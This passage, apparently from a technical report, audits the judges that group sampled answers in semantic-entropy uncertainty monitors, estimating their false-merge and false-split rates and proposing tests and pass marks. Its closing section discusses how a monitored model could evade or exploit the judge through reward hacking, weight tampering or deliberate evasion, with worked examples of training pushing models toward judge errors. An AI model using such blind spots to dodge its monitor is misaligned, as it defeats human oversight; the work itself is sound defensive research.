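| Kuhn and colleagues | DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | 300 samples each from TriviaQA and CoQA | Number not given | 92.7% and 95.3% accuracy |
| McCabe and colleagues | An NLI model, a prompted language model and embeddings | 131 questions, 100 answers each | One person | Pair agreement of 0.66 to 0.85 |
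| *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* | DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge | 100 questions, ten answers each | Claude 4.5, then human review | 94% accuracy |
| *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* | Five NLI models and GPT-4o | 55 pairs of problem-solving steps | Three people | 47.2% to 78.1% accuracy |

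None of them gives separate rates for false merges and false splits.

Later papers usually rely on the first check, in which Kuhn and colleagues labelled answers from the 13-billion-parameter OPT model. Their main text gives the judge's accuracy on CoQA as 95.5%, which is impossible with 300 labels. The appendix gives 95.3%, which corresponds to 286 correct. Assuming the samples were independent, the intervals for accuracy are 89% to 95% on TriviaQA and 92% to 97% on CoQA.

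How good 95.3% is depends on how many of the CoQA pairs were equivalent, which the paper doesn't report, but its cluster counts allow a rough estimate. The largest model's ten answers to a question fell into 1.27 clusters on average when it was right, which was 82.3% of the time, and 1.77 when it was wrong. These averages imply that the judge put between 80% and 96% of the pairs for a typical question in the same cluster. So a judge that always answered "equivalent" would probably have scored at least 80% on CoQA, and perhaps as high as the real judge.

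The judge's error rates also depend on how many of the 14 errors were false splits and how many were false merges. If 270 of the 300 pairs were equivalent and all 14 errors were false splits, the false-split rate was 5% and the judge made no false merges. If all 14 were instead false merges, the judge merged 14 of the 30 different pairs, or 47%. Kuhn and colleagues released their labelled pairs, so anyone with the judge can rerun it and count each type of error.

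McCabe and colleagues labelled answers more efficiently by having one person sort all 100 answers to each POTATO question into categories of meaning, which settles 4,950 pairs with 100 decisions. They compared these categories with groupings produced by an NLI model, a language model and embedding methods. The NLI model was a small DeBERTa-v3 that did not see the question. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, was prompted to judge entailment. The embedding methods turned each answer into a vector and grouped nearby vectors, using either a fixed radius (DBSCAN) or a method that adapts to the density of the vectors (HDBSCAN).

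| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information | Pair agreement | Pair agreement, one-meaning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| NLI model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
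| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The first three columns of figures cover questions whose answers had more than one meaning. Pair agreement is ordinary accuracy over pairs, so it has the reverse of the problem described above. If 100 answers split evenly over five meanings, 81% of the pairs differ in meaning, so a method that never merged any answers would score 0.81. Normalised mutual information measures how well the clusters predict the human categories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

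The Fowlkes–Mallows index is the geometric mean of the share of merged pairs that are really equivalent and the share of equivalent pairs that the method merged. It is better than accuracy because it ignores pairs that both the method and the person kept apart, but it still combines wrong merges and wrong splits into one number. On a single question, an index of 0.84 could mean that 29% of the merges were wrong and no equivalent pairs were split, or that 29% of equivalent pairs were split and every merge was right.

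A different kind of method comes first on each of the three measures, so the table doesn't show that any one method is best. The last column's label implies that it covers only questions whose answers all mean the same thing, in which case the false-split rate would be 11% for the NLI model and 20% for GPT-4o-mini. Relying on these rates is risky, because the column may well include other questions. If all the answers to a question meant the same thing, a wider DBSCAN radius should join more of them and could not lower agreement, yet agreement drops from 0.80 to 0.76 at the widest radius.

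The set-up also limits how far the results apply. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. Only one person annotated them, so it is unknown how often another annotator would have sorted them differently. The questions were chosen for having many right answers, so different meanings were probably much more common than in ordinary traffic.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* audited how the judge clustered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Claude 4.5 checked whether each cluster held only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings. People then reviewed Claude's annotations, so the audit was not blind. Most of the errors were refusals that the judge had put in separate clusters because they were worded differently,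 such as a long reply beginning "I am not sure, but...".

The reviewers saw Claude's opinion first, which makes it easier to miss whatever Claude missed. Both could overlook a subtle false merge, such as two similar names in one cluster. The paper also doesn't define what the 94% measures. If 94 of the 100 questions had entirely correct clusters, the interval for the failure rate is 3% to 12%, and each comparison may have failed as rarely as 0.7% of the time (assuming nine independent comparisons per question). If 94% of individual comparisons were right, the failure rate per comparison was 6%, nearly nine times as high.

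The creativity study, which compared six judges with human labels, has the clearest labelling design and the smallest sample. Three people independently decided whether entailment was present in each of 55 pairs of steps, and their majority vote served as the correct label. Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o had written the steps for practical problems such as improvising with household objects. The kappas between annotators were 0.49, 0.60 and 0.74. Because the labels were quite evenly divided, the mean of 0.61 corresponds to two annotators agreeing on roughly 80% of the pairs.

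| Judge | Pairs judged correctly, out of 55 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base-long-NLI | 43 | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | 40 | 72.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (GLUE MNLI) | 37 | 67.3% |
| BART-large-MNLI | 29 | 52.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 29 | 52.7% |
| RoBERTa-large-MNLI | 26 | 47.2% |

The majority label was "yes" for 26 pairs and "no" for 29, so a judge that ignored the text and always answered "no" would score 52.7%. None of the three judges did better. Two scored exactly 52.7%, and RoBERTa's score matches that of always answering "yes". The paper doesn't break down the errors, so these matches could be coincidences.

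The best judge's accuracy is 78%, with an interval from 66% to 87%, and its lead over GPT-4o is three pairs. The researchers also chose it because it scored highest on these same pairs, so its accuracy on new ones is likely to be somewhat lower. But 78% may be close to the highest accuracy possible with these labels, since the judge's kappa against the majority vote works out at between 0.54 and 0.59, about the same as the agreement between two people. The task is hard, and that difficulty affects any monitor of long, open-ended steps, whichever judge it uses.

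### Why a figure does not transfer between judges

One paper has already cited the 94% figure as evidence about a different kind of judge. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) test whether a model's confidence obeys the rules of probability. They use a language model, qwen3-30b-a3b, to group the sampled answers. They acknowledge that wrong grouping is a source of error, but argue that grouping by language models is highly reliable on factual questions. As evidence, they say that audits of "LLM-judge clustering pipelines" report about 94% accuracy, and they cite the temperature-scaling paper. But that paper's audit measured DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge, an NLI model, and used a language model, Claude, only to help check the clusters.

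The two judges do different tasks. DeBERTa compares two answers in both directions. The Qwen judge reads one answer at a time and either files it under an existing short label or creates a new one. Its prompt tells it to label every "I don't know" as "Unknown", and the confidence calculation then leaves refusals out. Excluding refusals should remove most of the errors that the audit found, but a labelling judge can make others, for instance by writing a label so broad that a later, different answer fits under it. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the Qwen judge's accuracy is above or below 94%.

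If the judge wrongly puts equivalent answers in different groups, these false splits could affect the paper's results. Matta and colleagues report that on 31% of two-step questions, the tested model was more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step alone, with the first step already supplied. They measure confidence as the share of 16 samples in the largest group. If all 16 samples agree on both questions but the judge wrongly splits off one answer to the second step, confidence in that step falls from 1 to 0.94, and the model falsely appears more confident in the whole question. Many of the reported gaps are larger than this, so false splits probably don't explain the whole 31%, but nobody has measured how much they do explain.

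Judges from the same family can differ in how well they match human labels. In the creativity study, two versions of DeBERTa-v3-large with different fine-tuning scored 67.3% and 52.7% on identical pairs. A single judge's score can also change with its input. Kuhn and colleagues found that theirs fell to 61% on high-temperature answers.

Accuracy also depends on the share of pairs that are equivalent. A judge that merges 10% of non-equivalent pairs and splits 2% of equivalent ones is 97.6% accurate if 95% of pairs are equivalent, but 91.6% accurate if only 20% are. The two error rates carry over to new traffic better than accuracy does, provided the judge, the input format and the type of answer stay the same. If any of those changes, it is safest to label a new sample.

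### Setting a pass mark

An auditor can work backwards from the number of missed alarms the operator will accept. For example, the operator might accept a judge whose errors hide at most 2% of the disagreements that should raise an alarm. If the monitor takes ten samples, uses the discrete score and raises an alarm above 0.4, then with two rival meanings it should raise an alarm for an 8/2 split (score 0.500) or anything more even, but not for a 9/1 split (0.325).

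How many false merges the monitor can survive depends on the split and on whether the errors are random. The table shows the highest false-merge rate that keeps missed alarms at 2%, assuming no false splits:

| True split | Errors that silence the alarm, if the larger group comes first | Limit if errors are independent | Limit if the judge always confuses certain meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 4 of the 5 later answers merged | 27% | 2% |
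| 7/3 | 2 of the 3 | 10% | 2% |
| 8/2 | 1 of the 2 | 1.3% | 2% |

For a 5/5 split, either group can come first. The limits for independent errors also allow for the smaller group coming first, which makes the alarm much harder to silence.

Real errors are probably partly random and partly systematic. For the 8/2 split, which is the most fragile, the share of missed alarms can't exceed about 1.8 times the false-merge rate, however the errors are related. A false-merge rate of 1% therefore keeps missed alarms under 2% for all of these splits, so 1% is the pass mark for this monitor. The pass mark would be different with another threshold or number of samples.

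To show with 95% confidence that the false merge rate is below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 pairs of truly different answers with no false merges, 475 with one, or 630 with two. A judge with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 pairs without a false merge, so it's worth planning for a larger sample from the start.

Sampling by verdict can require even more labels. In the earlier example, where the judge calls 90% of pairs equivalent, a false-merge rate of 1% means fewer than one merge in 1,100 is wrong. The auditor would have to label about 3,300 merged pairs without finding an error, or about 1,100 after leaving out identical strings. It may be easier to have people group all ten answers to each question, as McCabe and colleagues did with their 100, and then take one truly different pair from each question that has any. Questions about names and dates deserve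 a separate sample, because their false-merge rate can be high even when the overall rate is low.

The same reasoning gives a limit for false splits. If the operator accepts needless alarms on 5% of the questions the model answers consistently, and errors are independent, the false-split rate must stay below about 4% with a threshold of 0.4. With a threshold under 0.325, where one stray answer triggers an alarm, the rate must stay below 0.6%.

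None of the four studies could have shown that a judge meets the 1% mark. If the CoQA sample resembled the clusters described above, it contained at most about 60 pairs of different answers. Even without a single error, 60 pairs can only show that the false-merge rate is below 5%, and the 29 such pairs in the creativity study can only show that it is below 10%. McCabe and colleagues labelled far more pairs, but these came from 131 questions. Counting one pair per question, even a perfect record could not show a rate below 2%.

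## Testing the judge without human labels

An auditor may need hundreds of human labels to show that a judge rarely merges different answers, but can find many faults without any. Some verdicts contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong whatever the answers mean. The auditor can also write pairs of answers for which the correct verdict is known, or run a second judge on the same stored answers and see what changes.

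### Consistency tests

These tests use answers that the monitor has already stored. With ten answers per question, the auditor has the judge compare all 45 pairs and then checks five things:

- An answer is equivalent to itself, even with any exact-match check turned off.
- The same pair gets the same verdict on a second call.
- The verdict doesn't depend on which answer comes first.
- If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.
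- The clusters stay the same when the answers arrive in a different order.

Repeating a call matters most when the judge is a prompted language model. *Anchor and Check* ran its models through a hosted interface at temperature 0, where repeated calls should agree, but 7.7% of questions got a different answer the second time. Those calls produced answers rather than verdicts, but a judge behind the same kind of interface could vary too. The auditor should turn off any cache before repeating calls. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) store each verdict and reuse it, which saves money but would make a repeat test pass automatically.

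An NLI judge that gives the same result on repeated calls passes the order test automatically, because the two-way test already checks entailment in both directions. A judge that makes only one call may not pass. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, group answers by labelling one the "True Answer" in a prompt and asking a model whether the other is correct. If the "True Answer" is "1 October 1998" and the other is "1998", the model might well output "yes", but it might output "no" if the two were reversed.

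Testing three answers at a time gives a minimum error rate without any labels. Call a triple of answers broken if two of its pairs match and the third doesn't. Sameness of meaning is transitive, so every broken triple contains at least one wrong verdict. Ten answers form 120 triples, and each pair belongs to eight of them, so one wrong verdict can break at most eight triples. If a share f of the triples is broken, at least 120f/8 = 15f of the 45 verdicts are wrong:

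$$\text{share of wrong verdicts} \;\ge\; \frac{15f}{45} = \frac{f}{3}$$

The same bound holds for any number of answers. If 6% of all triples are broken, the judge is wrong on at least 2% of pairs. The test doesn't show which verdict in a triple is wrong, or whether the error is a false merge or a false split.

An auditor can measure how much broken triples affect the monitor by shuffling the answers a hundred times, clustering them each time, and counting how often the score crosses the alarm threshold. This requires no further calls to the judge once the auditor has all 45 verdicts. Suppose all ten answers mean the same thing, but the judge fails to recognize this for one pair. If either answer in that pair comes first, which happens 20% of the time, the other starts its own cluster and the score is 0.325. Otherwise the score is 0.

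*Anchor and Check* drew two separate sets of five answers to the same questions. In 9.9% of cases, all five answers agreed in one set but not in the other. If reshuffling alone changes a similar share of alarms, the order of the answers matters about as much as sampling noise.

A judge can pass all five tests and still be useless. A judge that labels every pair equivalent is consistent, and so is one that matches only identical strings. A judge that always treats "kiwano" and "kiwi" as the same also passes. Consistency tests can therefore show that a judge is unreliable, but not that its verdicts are right.

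### Edits with a known effect

The auditor can test whether the verdicts are right by editing an answer in a way that has a known effect on its meaning. The verdict should stay "same" if the edit only rewords the answer, and change to "different" if it alters a number, a name, a negation or who did what to whom.

The small test set below has two pairs for each of these four features, one that the judge should merge and one that it should keep apart:

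| Feature | Question | First answer | Second answer | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | How many moons does Mars have? | Mars has two moons. | Mars has 2 moons. | Same |
| Number | What is the daily dose? | The dose is 15 mg. | The dose is 50 mg. | Different |
| Name | Who was US president in 1962? | John F. Kennedy | JFK | Same |
| Name | Where did the firm build its factory? | Slovakia | Slovenia | Different |
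| Negation | Did the senator attend the vote? | She was absent. | She was not present. | Same |
| Negation | What did the appeal court do? | It upheld the ruling. | It did not uphold the ruling. | Different |
| Role | What happened at the auction? | The museum bought the painting. | The painting was bought by the museum. | Same |
| Role | What happened between the two firms? | Alder bought Birch. | Birch bought Alder. | Different |

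The judge should receive these pairs exactly as it does in the running monitor, with the same template, length limit and probability threshold. To score the test:

1. Run each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, count the pair as wrong.
2. Give the judge a point for a feature only if it gets both pairs right.
3. Count wrong merges and wrong splits separately.

Scoring by feature matters because a judge that merges every pair, or none, gets four of the eight pairs right but scores zero out of four on features. A judge that splits answers whenever only one contains "not" gets the appeal court pair right and the senator pair wrong, so it earns no point for negation.

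The judge's probabilities are worth recording as well as its labels. In the rewording experiment described earlier, Arakelyan and colleagues found that the models were noticeably less confident when a rewording changed their label. A pair that passes with an entailment probability of 0.52 may therefore fail after a slight rewording.

A failure on pairs this easy is informative, but a perfect score proves little. Even if the four "different" pairs were a random sample, judging them all correctly would only rule out a false-merge rate above about 53%. A serious test needs hundreds of pairs. A script can make many of them from the monitor's own answers by changing a year or swapping a place name. Negations and role swaps are harder to automate because the edited sentence has to stay grammatical.

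The auditor can also plant a disagreement in a full set of answers. The auditor picks a question where all ten stored answers contain the same number in different wordings, changes it to the same new number in two of them, and runs the monitor. If the original answers agreed, a perfect judge would give a discrete score of 0.500. The test shows whether the judge's errors would prevent an alarm.

A test with planted errors may exaggerate the judge's mistakes caused by word overlap, because an edited answer shares nearly all its words with the original, while a model's alternative answers may be worded quite differently. The test also covers only the weaknesses the auditor thought of. In addition, the expected verdict can depend on the question, as in the earlier example of a full date and a bare year.

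### Swapping the judge

In a judge swap, the auditor replaces the judge and keeps the sampled answers and the rest of the monitor fixed. The results depend on what the auditor compares, because two judges can produce the same AUROC while scoring individual questions differently, and the same score for a question while grouping its answers differently.

Luo and colleagues compared AUROC. They tested models that answer questions about images, using 2,000 questions each from VQAv2, a general set, and OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. The main judge was Qwen-7B, a prompted language model, and the alternative was the much smaller DeBERTa-small. They ran both with semantic entropy and with their own method, semantic divergence, which measures how the clusters change when the model sees only the relevant part of the image. The AUROC figures, in percent, are for answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

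| Judge | Method | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-small | Semantic entropy | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| DeBERTa-small | Semantic divergence | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen-7B | Semantic entropy | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen-7B | Semantic divergence | 78.4 | 79.6 |

In Luo and colleagues' results on VQAv2, changing the judge mattered about as much as changing the method, although they conclude that using the smaller judge changes performance only slightly. Semantic entropy scored 2.0 points higher with the larger judge, and the new method beat semantic entropy by 1.7 or 1.9 points, depending on the judge. Testing the new method with the larger judge and semantic entropy with the smaller one would make the method's improvement appear to be 3.9 points.

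These differences are uncertain. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, each VQAv2 figure would have a margin of error of nearly three points either way, although the margin on the difference should be smaller because both judges were tested on the same questions. The swap also changed the task, because DeBERTa predicts entailment, while Qwen is prompted to answer "no" if the answers are totally different and "yes" if they mean the same. The prompt doesn't cover answers that are partly different.

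Dai and colleagues ran *SePer* with seven judges and compared the scores on individual questions. The judges were five sizes of DeBERTa, from 86 million to 1.3 billion parameters, plus RoBERTa-large and BART-large. On six sets of simple questions, the scores from any two judges had a correlation above 0.85. On three sets that require several steps of reasoning, every correlation was above 0.7, and most were above 0.9. They conclude that the choice of entailment model matters little and that even the smallest is reliable.

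That conclusion is too strong for an uncertainty monitor. *SePer* measures how much probability a model gives to a known reference answer, so its judges mainly have to recognise that answer. Semantic entropy also depends on whether wrong answers match each other.

Two judges whose scores are highly correlated can still disagree seriously on some questions. Suppose each judge gives scores of 0 and 1 equally often, and the two give opposite scores on a share e of the questions. Their correlation is then 1 − 2e. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore compatible with opposite scores on 5% of questions, and 0.7 with 15%.

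Min and colleagues compared the cases that an audit flagged. Like the *VISTA* audit described earlier, theirs looks for models that give unusually uniform answers on sensitive topics. They sent 360 prompts to five models and drew six responses per prompt. The audit flagged a model if its responses nearly all had one meaning and at least 60% of the other models disagreed. They then repeated the analysis with three open models in place of GPT-4o-mini:

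| Judge | Cases flagged | Reported overlap with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 82% |

The reported 82% overlap for Llama is probably too high. It is 14 divided by 17, which would be right only if GPT-4o-mini had also flagged all 14 of Llama's cases. But the paper reports that Llama missed some climate cases and flagged different ones instead. If GPT-4o-mini had not flagged two of the 14, the judges shared 12 cases and the overlap was 71%.

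Min and colleagues describe the cases that the smaller judges missed as borderline, but GPT-4o-mini gave one of them the highest possible suspicion score. In that case, Mistral-7B had denied that any philosophical argument supports an uncertain stance on vaccination, and all four other models disagreed. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B both missed this case and another about Tesla's prices. An auditor who ran only those two judges would have seen them agree and had no reason to check either case.

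The smaller judges missed cases because they tended to label conflicting claims neutral instead of contradictory, so fewer models counted as disagreeing. This mistake wouldn't affect ordinary semantic entropy, since the two-way entailment test doesn't group a pair of answers under either label. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges can share errors than evidence of how well they cluster answers.

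### Replacing exact matching with an entailment model

*Anchor and Check* made a different swap in November 2026. Its main experiments treated two short answers as the same only if they matched after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. It then repeated the analysis for two question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, with an entailment model added. The table breaks down the fall in AUROC mentioned earlier:

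| Method | Exact matching | With entailment | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checked against another sample from the same model | 0.752 | 0.741 | −1.1 |
| Answer checked against a different model | 0.802 | 0.787 | −1.5 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.824 | 0.808 | −1.6 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.822 | 0.807 | −1.5 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples from each of two models | 0.828 | 0.802 | −2.6 |

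The swap also changed which method performed better. Drawing the ten samples from two models was slightly better than drawing them all from one under exact matching, but slightly worse under entailment. Answers from two models probably vary more in wording than answers from one, which gives the judge more chances to merge them, rightly or wrongly.

The judge was nli-deberta-v3-small, a model trained on MNLI and SNLI. The paper used it because the DeBERTa-large model used in the original semantic entropy work was too slow for 297,463 pairs. Two answers counted as the same if they matched exactly or if the judge found that each entailed the other, so the judge could only add matches to those found by exact matching. The fall in AUROC therefore can't be due to the judge splitting answers that exact matching had grouped.

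One person, unnamed in the paper, labelled the random sample of 200 merged pairs in the audit described earlier, judging 16 merges clearly wrong, 9 debatable and 175 acceptable. If the full run has the same 8% rate of clearly wrong merges, it contains almost 800 of them. Counting the debatable pairs as errors would raise the rate to 12.5%. Because the sample contained only merged pairs, the audit doesn't measure how many equivalent answers the judge failed to merge, and the labeller knew the judge's verdict on every pair.

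It's odd that AUROC fell when seven out of eight new merges were acceptable. The wrong merges may have lowered it more than the acceptable ones raised it, but the grading could also be responsible. The experiment marked an answer correct only if it was on a list of accepted forms, so it may have marked some right answers wrong because of their wording. If the model varied its wording on such a question, exact matching would give it a high uncertainty score, which would raise AUROC because the answer was marked wrong. Merging the wordings would lower both the score and AUROC, even though the judge was right to merge them. Undoing only the wrong merges and recomputing AUROC would help separate the two explanations, but the paper didn't test this.

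DeBERTa-large might not do as badly, since the paper expects that a larger model would avoid most of the wrong merges.

### Why a stable average does not clear the judge

If AUROC barely changes when an auditor swaps the judge, both judges may be good, or they may make the same mistakes. All seven judges in the *SePer* comparison had been fine-tuned on MNLI, so they could all have learned the same shortcuts from it. If they all treat answers with nearby years as equivalent, they will agree on those pairs and their scores will correlate well. Dai and colleagues didn't test for this.

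Disagreement between judges gives only a minimum error rate. When two judges give different verdicts on a pair, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 4% of pairs, their error rates add up to at least 4%, so at least one judge is wrong on 2% or more. But they could both be wrong on another 10% of pairs, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal it.

Rare errors also have little effect on an average. In an earlier example, a judge hid all disagreement for a tenth of the model's wrong answers, and AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.74. If it did so for one wrong answer in a hundred, AUROC would fall by only about 0.005. That drop is smaller than any difference between judges reported above, but the errors would matter a great deal if those answers were all drug doses.

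Averaging over different kinds of questions can hide even more. *Anchor and Check* also reports averages over six tasks, but the entailment model affected only two of those tasks. The fall of 1.6 points for semantic entropy with five samples therefore shrinks to 0.6 in the overall average.

Pooling questions from several datasets before computing AUROC can also inflate the score. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 31 signals, including semantic entropy from an entailment model, and tested it on seven question sets. Its AUROC was 0.81 on the pooled questions, but classifiers trained separately on each set scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The smaller training sets may explain part of this gap.

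Much of the pooled AUROC could also come from the classifier telling the datasets apart. The model was wrong on 27% of the questions in one dataset and 85% in another. A score based only on the error rate of each question's dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.78. Bera and colleagues don't show how much their classifier relies on this, but a judge could get much worse without changing a pooled AUROC much. An auditor should compute AUROC separately for each type of question and compare judges within each type.

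### Inspecting the disagreements

A judge swap is most useful for finding the pairs on which the two judges disagree. One of the judges is wrong about each of these pairs, so reading them finds mistakes much faster than reading a random sample. Ten answers to one question form 45 pairs, so if the judges disagree on 4% of pairs, there are about two to read.

The second judge should have different training from the first. For a monitor that uses an MNLI classifier, a large prompted language model is a better choice than another MNLI classifier, and it can be too slow for daily use because the audit runs only once. The auditor can then work through the results like this:

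1. Have both judges compare every pair of stored answers, and compute the uncertainty score from each set of verdicts.
2. Start with the questions where one judge's score raises an alarm and the other's doesn't.
3. Read the pairs that cause the difference without knowing which judge gave which verdict.
4. Sort the mistakes by type, such as dates, names, refusals or differences in detail.
5. Add each new type of mistake to the set of edited pairs, and test the judge on more examples.

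The reader should see the answers without any judge's explanation. Min and colleagues checked their clusters by hand and found no systematic errors, but each report they read included a summary by GPT-4o-mini, which had also judged the answers. A reader could easily believe that two answers really differ because a fluent summary describes a difference.

An auditor can't estimate an error rate from the pairs on which the judges disagree, because these are the hardest pairs and they leave out every error the judges share. To look for shared errors, the auditor can take the pairs that both judges merged and search for those with different numbers or names, or with a negation in only one answer. A short script can find most of these pairs. Many of the differences will be harmless, such as "two" and "2", but some may be errors, such as different years or drug doses that both judges treated as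 the same answer.

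## Whether a monitored model could exploit the judge

A labelled check or a judge swap measures the judge on the answers a model gives now. If the model changes and more of its answers fall where the judge makes mistakes, the old error rates no longer apply. That could happen in three ways, which require very different things:

| Case | What the model or attacker must know | What it must control | Evidence |
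|---|---|---|---|
| Training pressure: the judge's verdicts feed into the model's reward | Nothing | Nothing beyond the normal variation in its answers | Several experiments, including one semantic-entropy reward with an entailment judge |
| Tampering: an outside party alters the model | Which judge the monitor uses and where it errs | The model's weights or training data | An attack on a different measure of uncertainty |
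| Deliberate evasion: the model reasons about its monitor | That something compares its answers, and which differences the judge misses | The content of separate answers, written without sight of each other | No case in the works cited here |

*Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outside party can alter a model so that its uncertainty changes while its answers stay the same. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the options, and increased that uncertainty. They are not evidence that anyone has aimed such an attack at an equivalence judge. Still, many monitors use a public judge, so an attacker could probably find out where it errs. Raising the uncertainty score would do harm too, since people soon ignore a monitor that flags everything.

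Deliberate evasion would demand the most of a model. The monitor draws each answer in a separate run, so the model can't see its other answers while writing one. It would need a way of answering that evades the monitor across runs without coordination. None of the works cited here documents a model exploiting an equivalence judge unprompted. The training results below are not examples either, because training can push a model towards a judge's errors even if the model has no representation of the judge.

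### Training a summariser on an entailment reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an NLI model as the reward. The premise was a BBC news article and the hypothesis was the model's one-sentence summary. The total reward for a summary was

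$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailment}) \;+\; \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{summary})}{\pi(\text{summary})}$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the summariser it started from, and α sets how strongly the second term keeps π close to π₀. Both the summariser and the NLI model had 11 billion parameters. Human raters then checked 100 summaries from each system, with three raters per summary, and answered "no" if any detail in the summary lacked support in the article.

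| Summariser | Summaries the NLI model accepted | Human ratings of "supported" | Gap in points | Unsupported summaries accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 27.3% | 36.6 | 50% |
| After, held close to the original | 83.2% | 39.0% | 44.2 | 72% |
| After, held less closely | 94.7% | 56.6% | 38.1 | 88% |

The gap between the NLI score and human judgement is large, partly because the raters applied a strict standard, but it existed before training and hardly grew in the run with the most pressure. The raters also found that the summaries became better supported, and that 78% of the final summaries captured what mattered in the article, up from 62%. So the model didn't learn to exploit the judge at the expense of its summaries.

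The last column estimates the share of unsupported summaries that the NLI model accepted, which rose from about half before training to almost nine in ten afterwards. These figures are rough because they assume that the NLI model accepted every summary the raters accepted, and because they combine acceptance on the full test set with ratings on 100 summaries. Training removed the errors the NLI model could detect but left those it couldn't, which then made up most of the remaining errors.

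Roit and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can't correct factual errors that the NLI reward doesn't detect. They examined 39 summaries that a majority of raters had rejected, and the NLI model had accepted most of them. In 28, the summariser had added a small detail that the article didn't contain, typically a personal name, a number, a place or someone's role. Equivalence judges also make many of their wrong merges on names and numbers.

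The summariser also learned to include less information. Among 60 summaries whose verdict flipped during training, mostly from rejected to accepted, 27 had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest, and another 13 had replaced a specific statement with a broader one. A summariser with only 220 million parameters left out much more, and its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries. In an uncertainty monitor, vaguer answers would agree with each other more often, so the uncertainty score would fall even with a perfect judge, and the user would get less information.

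### Rewarding answers for agreeing with each other

A summary has to match an article that the model didn't write, but when semantic entropy is the training signal, the model writes both texts that the judge compares.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, built such a method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). It needs questions but no correct answers. The model answers a question G times, a judge clusters the answers, and each answer's reward is the share of answers in its cluster:

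$$r_i = \frac{|C(i)|}{G}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

C(i) is the cluster containing answer i. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, Aᵢ, is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative, so the model shifts towards the answers it already gives most often.

One false merge can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the correct year is 1815 and four of ten answers give it, while the other six are guesses, two each for 1847, 1848 and 1849. The table compares a perfect judge with one that treats nearby years as equivalent:

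| Answers | Reward, perfect judge | Advantage | Reward, judge that merges nearby years | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four say 1815 | 0.4 | +1.22 | 0.4 | −1.22 |
| Six are spread over 1847–1849 | 0.2 | −0.82 | 0.6 | +0.82 |

With the flawed judge, the model learns to guess years in the late 1840s. It doesn't have to settle on one, because any mixture of the three years gets the same reward as a single consistent answer.

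Zhang and colleagues warn that an entropy objective "may permit trivial solutions". For example, a model could become confident in wrong answers from its most frequent clusters without reasoning carefully. To guard against this, EMPO trains only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. It excludes questions above the upper threshold because the model is too unsure for its majority answer to be reliable, and questions below the lower one because more training on them adds little and risks overconfidence.

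These filters offer little protection against the judge's mistakes, because the entropy they use comes from the same clusters. In the example, the true entropy is 1.33 but the flawed judge's clusters give 0.67, so a question that the upper threshold should exclude could pass as one with moderate disagreement. If the judge merges all ten answers, the entropy is zero and EMPO drops the question. That stops further reinforcement, but training on that question then never corrects the problem. EMPO also omits the term that Roit and colleagues used to keep the model close to its starting point.

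The published results are good all the same:

| Method | Needs correct answers | Mathematics, average of five benchmarks | MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | Yes | 46.8% | 54.5% |
| EMPO | No | 48.1% | 50.1% |

The mathematics column is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other column is for Qwen2.5-7B. The more impressive mathematics result isn't evidence about entailment models, because EMPO compared those answers with simple text-matching rules. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so much of EMPO's gain there may come from learning to answer in the required format.

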